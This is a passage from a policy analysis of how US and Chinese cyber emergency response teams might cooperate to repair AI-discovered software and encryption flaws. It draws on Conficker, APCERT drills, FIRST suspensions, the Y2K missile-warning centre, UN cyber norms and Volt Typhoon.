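In cryptography the evidence is sometimes very easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described an attack by Mythos Preview that seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's public-key encryption. Anthropic released the finding to everyone at once, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

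In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that an attack that runs in a few hours on a weakened version of a scheme is extremely easy to verify. The finder can send out the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers secret keys, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's word. A Chinese cryptographer could run this check as well as an American one.

Disclosing this flaw openly carried almost no risk because no one was using HAWK. There were no hospital systems to update or messages to protect, so the only repair needed was to withdraw the proposal.

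### Weaknesses that the government heard about first

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

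Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, its technology chief told reporters (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and could not share all the details. Asked which systems were at risk, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Most secure websites, payments and software updates rely on these two families of public-key encryption.

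Everyone else heard on December 2, when the NSA urged the owners of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods built to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of mixed messages in which even specialists struggled to judge the danger and the price of bitcoin plunged. The companies' later statement was partly meant to calm people down and did not disclose how close anyone was to a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that the laboratories had privately given the NSA a more worrying assessment.

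A weakness in the mathematics can't be patched, so the owners of browsers, bank cards, routers and power-station controllers have to replace the method itself. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace it in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital with 15-year-old scanners will take much longer. The NSA says adversaries are already recording messages and keeping them until they can read them, and replacing the method won't protect those messages.

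An embargo on the details may therefore have to last for years. If another laboratory has a 30% chance each year of finding the same weakness, the chance that nobody finds it during a three-year migration is only 34%. At 6% a year, it would be 83%. The true annual chance is unknown, but two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests it may not be low.

### What China heard, and what it could use

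China's press appears to have worked from the same public statements as everyone else. In *Science and Technology Daily*, an official newspaper, Hu Dingkun (2026) noticed that the American agencies wrote of "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. Hu concluded that the Americans had made several finds, probably more dangerous than the theoretical attack that Anthropic had published on November 30. The article also cites posts by Prince and by Yehuda Lindell, an Israeli cryptographer, who judged that nobody could use the weakness today and that the hurry was meant to leave a safety margin.

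Hu's reading shows how much a warning reveals even without technical details. A Chinese research team now knows that a flaw exists and has a good idea of where to look. The announcement resembles a public patch in that respect, except that most of the world's systems will not have the repair for years.

The announcement also gave Chinese defenders the advice they most needed. Engineers usually need to know where a software flaw is before they can fix it, but a bank can replace its encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old method. Washington could therefore in effect tell China to start repairs without revealing how to attack the old encryption. Joint repair of this kind of flaw could begin without either side sharing an unpatched weakness.

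China may not trust the advice, since the NSA has a poor record of advising on encryption. In 2014 the US standards agency withdrew a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it contained a backdoor. Chinese state television gave a newer reason for doubt in its report *AI Cracks "Quantum-Resistant" Ciphers* (2026), which covered Anthropic's November 30 papers describing a theoretical attack on some of the new American standards. Wang Anyu, a researcher at Tsinghua, said on the programme that the attack needs a large quantum computer that does not yet exist and poses no practical threat. But he thought it showed the standards were less solid than people had believed. The broadcaster told viewers there was no need to panic and praised a Tsinghua design that avoids the suspect mathematical structure.

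China is choosing its own post-quantum standards, and in September 2026 it published 119 proposals and invited researchers everywhere to attack them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a team from universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in two months. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of them, and the team rated 25 of those 63 critical. The Shanghai AI Laboratory separately found weaknesses in three proposals and notified their designers. So Chinese laboratories already use AI to find cryptographic flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. These results don't show that a Chinese model could repeat the American discovery, because new proposals are much easier targets than RSA, which mathematicians have attacked for almost 50 years.

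They do support Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argued in a *Fortune* essay that week for careful disclosure but against slowing down research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies cite Goldwasser's argument and promise tighter security around the findings, but announce no pause. If she is right, keeping the details from China allows more time for the migration, and that time is most useful if everyone uses it to migrate.

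The NSA has a reason to want China to migrate slowly. SM2, China's own standard for public-key encryption, uses elliptic curves, so if Prince's hint is accurate, the weakness may also expose Chinese government and banking traffic. The NSA, which received the discovery first, collects that traffic. The two companies have said that the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards, but not whether any of China's 119 proposals relies on the same mathematics. A simple yes or no for each proposal would help Beijing avoid adopting a broken standard, but it would also narrow the search for anyone trying to work out what the Americans had found.

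## What has cooperation between emergency response teams achieved?

National emergency response teams have shared reports of attacks for more than two decades, often while their governments were quarrelling. They have seldom shared information about unpatched flaws. The largest joint effort to include both Chinese and American engineers was against the Conficker worm in 2009, and companies and internet registries did most of the work.

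### What the teams send each other

Most messages between the teams are attack reports. Suppose that on February 15, five days before the Sichuan hospital installs Pixfold's update, a criminal takes over the hospital's image server and uses it to host a fake login page for an Ohio bank. The bank tells CISA, which sends CNCERT/CC the server's internet address, the time and a copy of the page. CNCERT/CC finds the hospital through its network provider and gets the page taken down. The page can no longer collect the bank customers' passwords, and the hospital learns that someone has broken in.

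This takes little trust, because the report contains almost nothing that China could use to attack anyone. Information about unpatched flaws is more sensitive, but friendly teams share it. Japan's JPCERT/CC, for example, has for years worked with CERT/CC in the United States to get flaws fixed before they become public.

American and Chinese officials have also worked together on repairs, at least briefly. In 2010 the American researcher Dillon Beresford found a flaw in KingView, Chinese software that controls industrial plants. He wrote to the maker and to CNCERT/CC, got no reply, and published attack code in January 2011. CNCERT/CC then admitted that it had overlooked his email, and the maker issued a patch. That June, after working with the Chinese side on a fix, the US government's response team for industrial systems announced flaws that Beresford had found in a second Chinese product,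 ForceControl. American officials thus helped to repair Chinese industrial software that their own spies might have preferred to leave unfixed, although they had less to lose because a private researcher already knew about the flaws and could publish them.

Help in the other direction has been harder since China's 2021 rules, because CNCERT/CC would need special authority to send CISA an unpublished flaw.

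### CNCERT/CC's foreign cases

The Chinese team's foreign contacts have grown steadily. The figures below come from China Daily's *'Cooperation needed' to fight cyberthreats* (2013), slides by Yunqian Zhu of CNCERT/CC, and China Daily (2022).

| Year | Foreign partner organisations | Countries or regions | Agreements | Cross-border cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 91 | 51 | 12 | 961 |
| 2014 | 144 | 63 | not given | not given |
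| 2022 | 274 | 81 | 33 | over 10,000 in six months |

The rise in cases is probably due partly to a change in counting. CNCERT/CC also gave a second figure for 2012, about 5,000 online threats handled through international cooperation. The 2022 total covers phishing, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a site with traffic), malicious scanning, malware and vulnerabilities. The vulnerability cases could be exchanges of unpatched flaws, or they could equally be computers that lacked a widely known patch.

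None of these totals gives the American share. The best figure comes from Huang Chengqing, then the team's director, who said in June 2013 that the United States had sent it 32 cases in the first four months of the year. He said his team had dealt promptly with most of them, except for a few that lacked sufficient proof. At that rate, the United States would have sent 96 cases in a year, a modest number for two countries with so many computers and about a tenth of the number of cross-border attacks counted in 2012.

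The contact goes back to the Chinese team's first years. *Capacity Building on Cyber Security* (2014), a Chinese presentation in the ASEAN Regional Forum, lists the team's early international work, starting in 2001 with work on attacks between Chinese and American hackers and on Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server software. In March 2010 the Chinese and American governments began a dialogue on internet security, according to Beijing Review (2011).

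The clearest repair involved Microsoft, an American company, which found in 2012 that some new computers on sale in China came with counterfeit Windows and malicious software already installed. One of the malicious programs, Nitol, added each computer it infected to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by a criminal. Many of these machines received their commands through addresses under 3322.org, a Chinese-owned domain. Microsoft won control of the domain in an American court, then settled with its owner, who agreed to redirect the malicious addresses to a server run by the Chinese response team, CNCERT/CC. The team could then see which computers needed cleaning.

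In 2013 Huang said that he had "mountains of data" on attacks from the United States but that it would be irresponsible to blame the American government for them. By December 2024 his old team was openly blaming that government. Global Times' *CNCERT handles two US cyberattacks targeting major Chinese tech firm, institution* (2024) reports the team's accusation that American attackers had stolen commercial secrets from two Chinese organisations. In one case, the team said, a suspected US intelligence operation had used a flaw in document security software. Governments on both sides now make such accusations regularly, and a team that publicly accuses the other government of an attack will find it awkward to ask that government's technicians for help soon afterwards.

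### China, Japan and South Korea

The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea signed a memorandum in December 2011 on handling incidents together. According to Beijing Review, China and South Korea had already worked together in May 2010, when they stopped hackers in South Korea from attacking a Chinese website that sold ringtones.

The arrangement soon had to survive a serious dispute. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought islands that China also claims, and crowds attacked Japanese shops in Chinese cities. The three countries' leaders did not hold another joint summit until November 2015, but the countries' response teams began meeting regularly in 2013. The leaders' summits lapsed again from 2019 to 2024. The three countries' technology ministers met in Suzhou in April 2025, in what the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *7th China-Japan-Korea ICT Ministers’ Meeting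 Held in Suzhou, China* calls a resumed process.

Relations between China and Japan broke down again in November 2025, after Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. In August 2026, all three countries still had teams in the same regional exercise.

The contact has outlasted political disputes, probably because the teams deal with phishing pages and hijacked servers, which no government wants to defend. It is much harder to say what they have fixed. Being able to reach each other during a crisis is useful even if it produces no statistics, but it is weak evidence that the three teams would trust each other with an unpatched flaw.

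### APCERT's drills

APCERT, a group of Asia-Pacific response teams that CNCERT/CC helped to found in 2002, held the August exercise. TWCERT/CC (2026), Taiwan's team, lists 23 participating teams from 18 member economies. These included China and Taiwan, as well as India and Pakistan, which had fought a short war in May 2025. No American team took part.

APCERT uses the term "economies" so that Beijing and Taipei can belong to the same group. Even so, the name for Taipei's economy is still unsettled. TWCERT/CC lists itself under Taiwan in its 2026 announcement but appears under Chinese Taipei in its account of another drill.

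In the 2026 drill, the teams investigated an imaginary break-in through remote management software, which lets a company's technicians control its computers from a distance. They worked out how the attacker had got in and practised helping the victims. The other drill was closer to joint repair. It involved malicious code that an AI had produced unintentionally and attacks on flaws in open-source software. Participants learn whom to call and whether the other team answers. They don't have to share anything secret, because the organisers invent the incident.

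Membership has held up fairly well. According to Digital News Asia's *APCERT completes drill on evolving threats and financial fraud*, 26 teams from 20 economies took part in the 2016 drill, just over ten years later. The group also keeps its members informed about one another's work through its annual report. The report for 2023 (APCERT, 2024) includes chapters for CNCERT/CC and for teams as small as Tonga's.

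APCERT may be most useful to Washington and Beijing as an indirect channel. Japan's and South Korea's teams work closely with American ones and also know their Chinese counterparts, so they could pass on an urgent warning. They would be poor intermediaries for details of an unpatched flaw, because each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak.

### FIRST and its suspensions

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the main body in which American and Chinese teams can meet. It dates from 1990 and has more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK. They include teams from governments, companies and universities. Members share intelligence about threats, attend the same conferences and get to know people they may later have to call in an emergency.

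In September 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei on legal advice after the United States changed its export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. It was unclear whether information shared by members counted as a restricted technology export, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2019). FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, plainly disliked the result and called for limits on how sanctions affect incident responders. TechNode (2019) warned that the suspension could put Huawei's many customers at risk.

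Huawei was excluded because it was on an American trade blacklist, not because it was Chinese; Alibaba, another Chinese company, was a FIRST member at the time. A clearer exemption for security work might have kept Huawei in FIRST. Its product security team is still listed in the directory of TF-CSIRT, a separate European network, so other teams can at least find its contact details.

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its members from Russia and Belarus on the basis of nationality, including the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky (2022) replied that the decision undermined the trust on which the whole profession depends.

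Other members understandably wanted the Russians out, because Ukrainian teams were fighting off Russian attacks and could hardly discuss them on a list that Russian officials might read. But the suspension also cut off the people defending Russian hospitals from colleagues abroad, just when a mistake or a runaway worm was most likely to cross the border. Russia's national team still takes part in some international discussions, and in 2025 it gave its views for a study by the UN's disarmament research institute.

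FIRST described both suspensions as temporary. An arrangement between rival states would need a more specific commitment, such as a list of warnings that suspended members would still receive. Otherwise sanctions or a war could suddenly end the exchange, even if the engineers on both sides wanted to continue it.

Chinese engineers also have less influence in FIRST than one would expect for a country of China's size. None of the ten directors that FIRST named in 2026 comes from a Chinese organisation. CISA was the local host of that year's annual conference, in Denver. The next conference is in Bangkok, which Chinese engineers can reach without an American visa.

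### Conficker: blocking a worm together

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network. The Conficker worm appeared four weeks later and spread to computers without the patch. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it.

Every day each infected computer generated the same list of 250 internet domain names and tried them one after another to check for new instructions. The worm's author could send instructions to millions of machines by registering just one of the names. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its list, so they could predict the names and register them first. They pointed the names at "sinkholes", servers that record which computers connect but send them no instructions.

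The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how this became an international effort. Microsoft, ICANN (the body that coordinates the domain name system), registries, antivirus companies and academics formed a group in early February 2009. By then a second version of the worm was using domain names ending in .cn, so the group needed China's help.

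Getting China's help was easier than the organisers had feared. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that ICANN's staff put the researchers in touch with CNNIC, the registry for .cn. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked the domain names. Some analysts said the authorities even seized names that already had owners, without checking who the owners were. The public announcement of the group on February 12 listed CNNIC alongside Microsoft and ICANN.

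China would not pool its data, however. The group kept most of its sinkhole records at Georgia Tech, a university that members considered neutral, while China ran its own sinkhole. The Rendon Group says that attempts to share the data between China and the United States led to conflict. The records showed which computers the worm had infected, and so which ones had weak defences. A spy agency would find that list useful, even though the flaw was public and had a patch.

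The author replied with a version that chose from 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. The group had less than three weeks to block them. ICANN contacted more than 100 country registries, some of which would not block names without a court order. One accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, and the group had blocked every name by April 1, 2009, when the new version began using them.

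By the end of that year the group had more than 300 member organisations, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Each month the group sent the registries a list of the domain names the worm was due to use over the next several months. Software then checked that each name was blocked before the worm was due to use it.

The defence had gaps. In March, mistakes left a few domain names unregistered, and nearly a million computers moved to the newer version. That version could pass instructions directly from one infected computer to another, without using a domain name. In April the author used this route to install fake antivirus software meant to frighten people into paying. He never launched the large attack many had feared. Most members credited the group with preventing it, but nobody knows what he intended.

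### Conficker: the machines nobody cleaned

The group did much worse at cleaning up infected computers, an effort one member called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers still had one of its first two versions, though the number of internet addresses with the newest version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December.

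Some owners of counterfeit copies of Windows avoided updates or could not install them. Conficker also got into computers attached to hospital equipment. Technicians cleaned those computers, but the worm came back when someone plugged in an infected USB stick.

The case offers some encouragement for joint repair, because China helped quickly when a block didn't require it to reveal secrets and the worm threatened everyone. But even a friendly, well-connected group could not get a months-old patch onto millions of computers. More advance notice would not have helped, because the owners of those computers needed someone to contact them and, in many cases, install the patch for them.

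National response teams played a small part. Staff from America's CERT/CC asked one registry company for help early on, but people from US-CERT, then the government's own team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. One member described the US government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge." Other members were glad the government stayed in the background, because they thought a government lead would politicise dealings with other countries. Its absence may have made it easier for China to agree, but this is a guess, because none of the 15 members the Rendon Group interviewed came from CNNIC.

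### The year 2000: sharing a screen

American and Russian officers cooperated more closely at the end of 1999 over a widely known fault. Many old computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Each country worried that the other's missile warning system would go blank or show an attack that was not happening.

Russia had broken off most military contacts that spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but in September the two defence ministers agreed to set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. From late December until mid-January, Russian officers sat beside Americans there, monitored data from the American warning system and had telephone lines to Moscow. If a Russian screen had shown incoming missiles, the officers in Colorado could have told Moscow at once whether the American system showed them too.

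The date change caused no false alarm. The officers saw Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya on New Year's Eve, and nobody mistook them for an attack on the United States. A system that processed data from American spy satellites failed for several hours that night, but it was not part of the missile warning network.

Each country had fixed its own computers, and the officers at the centre repaired no software. Their task was to keep a missed fault from starting a war. The arrangement worked partly because the Americans showed the Russians only selected launch data, which revealed little about the sensors that collected it. It also helped that the date of the danger was fixed, so both governments knew when the Russians would go home.

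In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent by opening a joint centre in Moscow, but disputes over matters such as tax and legal liability delayed it, and it never opened. AI-found flaws have no fixed date after which the risk passes, so an arrangement for them would more closely resemble the permanent centre planned for Moscow than the temporary one in Colorado.

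A smaller version could still be useful during an emergency such as PHP2Shell. If thousands of Chinese servers started attacking American ones, a CNCERT/CC engineer on an open line could say that criminals had taken over the Chinese servers. American officials would not have to believe the engineer, but they could ask for evidence straight away. The crisis line that the United States and Russia agreed to set up in 2013 serves a similar purpose.

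### Technical diplomats and security officials

In *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (2018), which draws on interviews with team members, Leonie Tanczer, Irina Brass and Madeline Carr argue that response teams practise a kind of diplomacy. They describe a community whose shared technical knowledge and habits sometimes let it work around tensions that stop politicians. The regional drills fit that description well, as does the Conficker group, many of whose core members already knew each other when the worm appeared.

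One problem is that many national teams now answer to security agencies. Britain's and Canada's teams are part of signals-intelligence agencies, and Russia's main centre is part of the FSB, its domestic security service. China's CNCERT/CC has ties to the Ministry of State Security. An engineer on such a team may sincerely want to fix a hospital's server while colleagues want to break into it.

Interviews with 12 national teams in the summer of 2025, including Russia's and Japan's, suggest that this matters in practice. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, the UN institute's study (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), lists close ties to defence bodies and the politicisation of technical work among the causes of distrust. Some teams share information only in exchange for something, or respond to a request only once the incident has begun to harm their own country. The study recommends that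 states keep their teams' neutral role separate from other government work. Under a UN norm, states should also not attack each other's response teams (see the next section).

A response team that belongs to an intelligence agency has advantages among allies. In 2026, Britain's team heard of the weakness in public-key encryption through classified channels that an independent team might not have had. The same connection would make Beijing wary of sending the team an unpatched flaw.

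A selfish team is less of a problem when the flaw is in shared code, because its own country needs the same patch. Staff turnover may be harder to overcome. Dominioni and Hinkel found that cooperation suffers when the person who knew a foreign counterpart leaves, and a memorandum cannot replace that personal contact.

### Could the teams handle AI-scale volumes?

The teams were busy before AI-found flaws arrived in large numbers. HKCERT, Hong Kong's team, handled 15,877 incidents in 2025, a record and 27% more than the year before. Phishing made up 57% of the incidents. Nothing suggests that AI caused the increase, but a team this busy has little spare time for a new kind of work.

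In June 2026 FIRST forecast that the CVE catalogue would grow by about 66,000 flaws that year, or about 180 a day. The count was then running 46% above FIRST's February forecast, partly because of AI. FIRST also found that the risk from flaws attackers were likely to exploit had stayed flat. Teams may therefore cope better than one would expect from the total if someone identifies the few dangerous flaws.

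The American side has fewer people for this work. CISA lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025, and when experienced people leave, an agency also loses their foreign contacts. In April of that year, the contract that pays for the CVE catalogue came within a day of running out. Katie Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC can afford enough analysts for Gold Eagle.

Coordinators' workload could grow quickly. Anthropic had reported about 2,550 open-source flaws nearly five months after Glasswing began, and it aims to bring in a coordinator when maintainers do not answer. If it did so for one report in ten, coordinators would receive about 51 cases a month, enough to occupy seven people full time at three working days per case. This is a rough estimate for a single company, and the one in ten and the three days are guesses. If a Chinese laboratory sent a similar number, some of its reports would be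 duplicates, but a coordinator would have to read them to find out.

The Conficker group never had as many as seven paid staff. Members did much of the work at night and at weekends, and several described burnout. Those who said how many full-time people would have helped wanted no more than five. Members disagreed about whether the profession could have handled two worms like Conficker at once. One said "no chance", while another thought this situation had already occurred, and that Zeus, a program that stole banking details, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

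Yet within weeks the same group went from blocking 250 names a day to blocking 50,000 a day. This was possible because every name needed the same treatment and a computer could check the result. Sorting unpatched flaws is different because each one requires someone to understand a particular program. AI already helps PHP's security team with that sorting and will probably take on more of it.

Warning people that they have not installed a patch is much more like blocking domain names. A scan finds the servers that still run an old version, and software sorts their addresses by country and sends each national team its own list. CNCERT/CC coordinates over 100,000 incidents a year, according to China Daily's *The shining stars of cyberspace forging a digital future* (2022), and has the contacts to pass the warnings on. If CISA sent it only Chinese addresses, the list would not reveal vulnerable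 American machines, so the exchange could avoid part of the quarrel over Conficker's data. China would still have to accept American scans of its networks, although anyone with an internet connection can already scan them.

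## What do UN norms ask of states, and have they been kept?

The United States, China and Russia have all agreed that states should share remedies for software flaws, help one another when attackers strike critical infrastructure, and not harm each other's emergency response teams. These are among the eleven norms of state behaviour in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 governments, including these three, adopted by consensus. The United States had wanted several of the norms, including those on infrastructure and response teams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*.

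On December 23, 2015, the General Assembly called on every UN member to be guided by the report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

### Five norms that bear on repair

The norms take their letters from paragraph 13 of the 2015 report, where "ICT" stands for information and communications technologies.

| Norm | What states should do | In the Pixfold example |
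|---|---|---|
| 13(f) | Not carry out or knowingly support activity, contrary to international law, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services | Neither government uses the flaw to shut down the other's hospital |
| 13(g) | Take "appropriate measures to protect their critical infrastructure" | Each government gets its own hospitals to install the update |
| 13(h) | "Respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to stop attacks coming from their own territory | If an attack on Sichuan comes through a server in Ohio, Washington answers Beijing's request to stop it |
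| 13(j) | "Encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share information on available remedies | Researchers report the flaw privately, and each government passes on news of the patch |
| 13(k) | Not harm the systems of another state's authorised response team, or use their own team for attacks | Hackers working for either state leave CISA's and CNCERT/CC's computers alone |

A second group, from 25 governments and again including all three rivals, wrote the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which explains what each norm involves in practice. Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The experts gave the examples of health care, power, water, finance, telecommunications, elections and the technical systems that keep the internet running. They added that leaving something off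 the list does not condone attacks on it. Under 13(f), a government should review its own cyber operations to make sure they respect the norm.

Under norm 13(h), a state should offer whatever help it can reasonably give, but it isn't expected to guarantee a result. The experts recommended standard forms, such as a reply that might include an acknowledgement of the request and details of what help is available, when and on what terms. They also wrote, in their guidance on norm 13(c), which concerns attacks launched from a state's territory, that a state giving assistance should not use the opportunity to attack the state it is helping. States that repair flaws jointly would need to make a similar promise not to exploit those flaws against each other.

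The guidance on 13(j) is looser. States "could consider" rules for how officials handle vulnerabilities, limits on the commercial sale of vulnerabilities, and legal protection for researchers. Disclosure should also be consistent with domestic law, which leaves room for China's two-day reporting rule. China issued that rule in July 2021, the month the UN published this guidance.

For norm 13(k), the experts advised governments not to politicise response teams and to keep the teams' work separate from other state functions. Few large powers fully meet that standard, since their teams often have ties to security agencies.

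### What the norms leave out

The norms are voluntary and, the 2015 experts wrote, do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. No court or UN body rules on whether a state has broken a norm.

Spying is the largest gap. If an intelligence agency uses the Pixfold flaw to copy patients' records in Ohio without damaging anything or interrupting any service, 13(f) doesn't clearly apply. Governments have never agreed on a general ban on peacetime espionage, though lawyers dispute how far a state may go inside another's networks. 13(f) also doesn't clearly apply when an agency leaves itself a hidden way into the server for use in a war, because any damage would come later, if at all.

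Norm 13(j) sets no deadline for reporting flaws and doesn't forbid states from stockpiling them. It calls on states to encourage reporting but doesn't specify what their own spies must do with the flaws they find. The duty to share also covers only "available remedies", and a flaw that nobody has patched may have none. Of the five degrees of cooperation, 13(j) clearly supports publishing patches and arguably supports giving advance notice of them. It gives a state little basis for demanding details of an unpatched flaw.

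In their 2021 guidance on norm 13(i), which covers supply chains, the experts went further and suggested that states consider national measures to prohibit the exploitation of product vulnerabilities that may compromise systems. Read literally, this would rule out most hacking by intelligence agencies. But it is only a suggestion, and neither the United States nor China acts as though bound by it.

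### A report, a directory and a permanent forum

After 2021, a working group open to every UN member took over. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), adopted by consensus that July, reaffirmed the eleven norms. Governments could not agree on new norms and did not finish a checklist of practical steps for following the existing ones. They expressed concern about the growing market in vulnerabilities and hacking tools but noted that states could use such tools lawfully.

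The paragraph on AI mentions AI-generated malware and deepfakes, and the possibility that new technology will create both vulnerabilities and security solutions. It does not discuss AI that searches existing software for flaws. It also calls for preparing to move to post-quantum cryptography, so UN members had agreed that this repair was needed nearly 17 months before the NSA's urgent call of December 2, 2026.

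The group's most practical product is a directory of national contacts, launched on May 9, 2024. Participating states name diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can call about a serious incident. More than 115 of the UN's 193 members had joined by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). UN staff send the contacts a test message every six months, and the chair ran a four-day simulation in March 2025. The UN has also drafted a form for requests, but governments want to keep it optional so that it doesn't slow anyone down in an emergency.

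In an emergency like Pixfold's, the directory could tell an official in Beijing whom to call in a country that CNCERT/CC has never dealt with. It is less useful between Beijing and Washington, whose teams already know how to reach each other. The working group's report describes tests and an exercise, but no use of the directory in a real emergency. In July 2026 the European Union was still urging governments to put existing confidence-building measures into practice, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

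That appeal came at the first full session of the Global Mechanism, held in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. The new body is a permanent UN forum on ICT security that follows six expert groups and two working groups, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. It makes every decision by consensus, so any one state can block progress, and in March its members could not adopt an agenda.

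They adopted one in July but then argued over who could attend. Governments had vetoed 50 of the outside organisations that applied to take part, and Canada said Russia alone had raised 43 objections, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia replied that the organisations it rejected had made unfounded political accusations about cyberattacks, and complained that others had blocked Russian groups. The dispute matters for repair because most of the people who write and distribute patches work outside government. Canada, Switzerland and others say the vetoes do not apply to the informal thematic groups, which are due to first meet from December 7 to 11, 2026.

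### What governments said about AI-found flaws

At the July session, several governments discussed AI that finds software flaws. Germany came closest to addressing repair. Its delegate said that open-source maintainers were under growing strain and that patch priorities needed rethinking, which is hardest for small countries, according to the United Nations transcript of the third meeting. Latvia warned that AI could produce attacks faster than defenders could respond. France feared a new divide between countries with access to the leading models and everyone else. Canada cited a warning it had issued jointly with the United States and three other allies about models that find zero-days and build attacks on their own.

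China's delegate said that the latest models had turned a theoretical risk into a real one. The delegate also criticised "small circle governance" and leaving decisions to private companies. The delegate named no company but probably meant arrangements like Project Glasswing. China proposed global standards and a system for testing the risks of large models. Such tests could show governments what a model can find, but someone would still have to repair the flaws.

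The United States wanted practical work on the eleven norms and offered its industry's expertise to countries with weak defences. Its delegate ruled out a treaty while some members were attacking others. Russia wants a treaty. It also asked for a better contact directory and proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association. In the debate on threats, Russia's delegate warned that large technology companies, including AI developers, were working for intelligence agencies. None of the three states offered in that debate to share flaws or patches.

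### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies exposed a Chinese state group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It typically got in through known flaws or zero-days in routers, firewalls and similar equipment. The agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, since its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying.

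They published the hackers' techniques, examples of their commands and the digital fingerprints of some files, which let other organisations search their own networks. They did not publish the intelligence that tied the group to Beijing. One victim, the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, later said that hackers had spent more than 300 days inside its systems. The security company Dragos, which investigated, linked them to Volt Typhoon and said they had taken data about how the grid operated.

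Nobody has publicly linked Volt Typhoon to a power cut or a failed water supply, so Beijing could argue that even if the American findings are correct, it has damaged nothing and has not broken 13(f). Instead, it denies the findings, which its foreign ministry called disinformation. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports claiming that American agencies had made up the story to win money and surveillance powers from Congress, and that the real culprit was a criminal ransomware gang. Its evidence included internet addresses that researchers had linked to both groups. This is weak evidence, because Volt Typhoon hid behind hijacked routers, and more than one group can use the same hijacked machine.

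The denial became harder to believe after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in December 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following April that the Chinese side had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning. The newspaper's sources also described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous. No transcript is public, and China has not confirmed the account. If the Americans understood correctly, Beijing sees its access to American utilities as leverage, which it would give up by helping to repair the flaws its hackers use.

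### China's accusation over its clocks

On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long hacking campaign against the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks rely on its signal. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by using a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on the center's staff. The ministry said the NSA entered the center's computers with stolen passwords in 2023, then used 42 hacking tools against its internal network. It said the agency had also tried to gain the ability to sabotage the timing system, but it reported no disruption.

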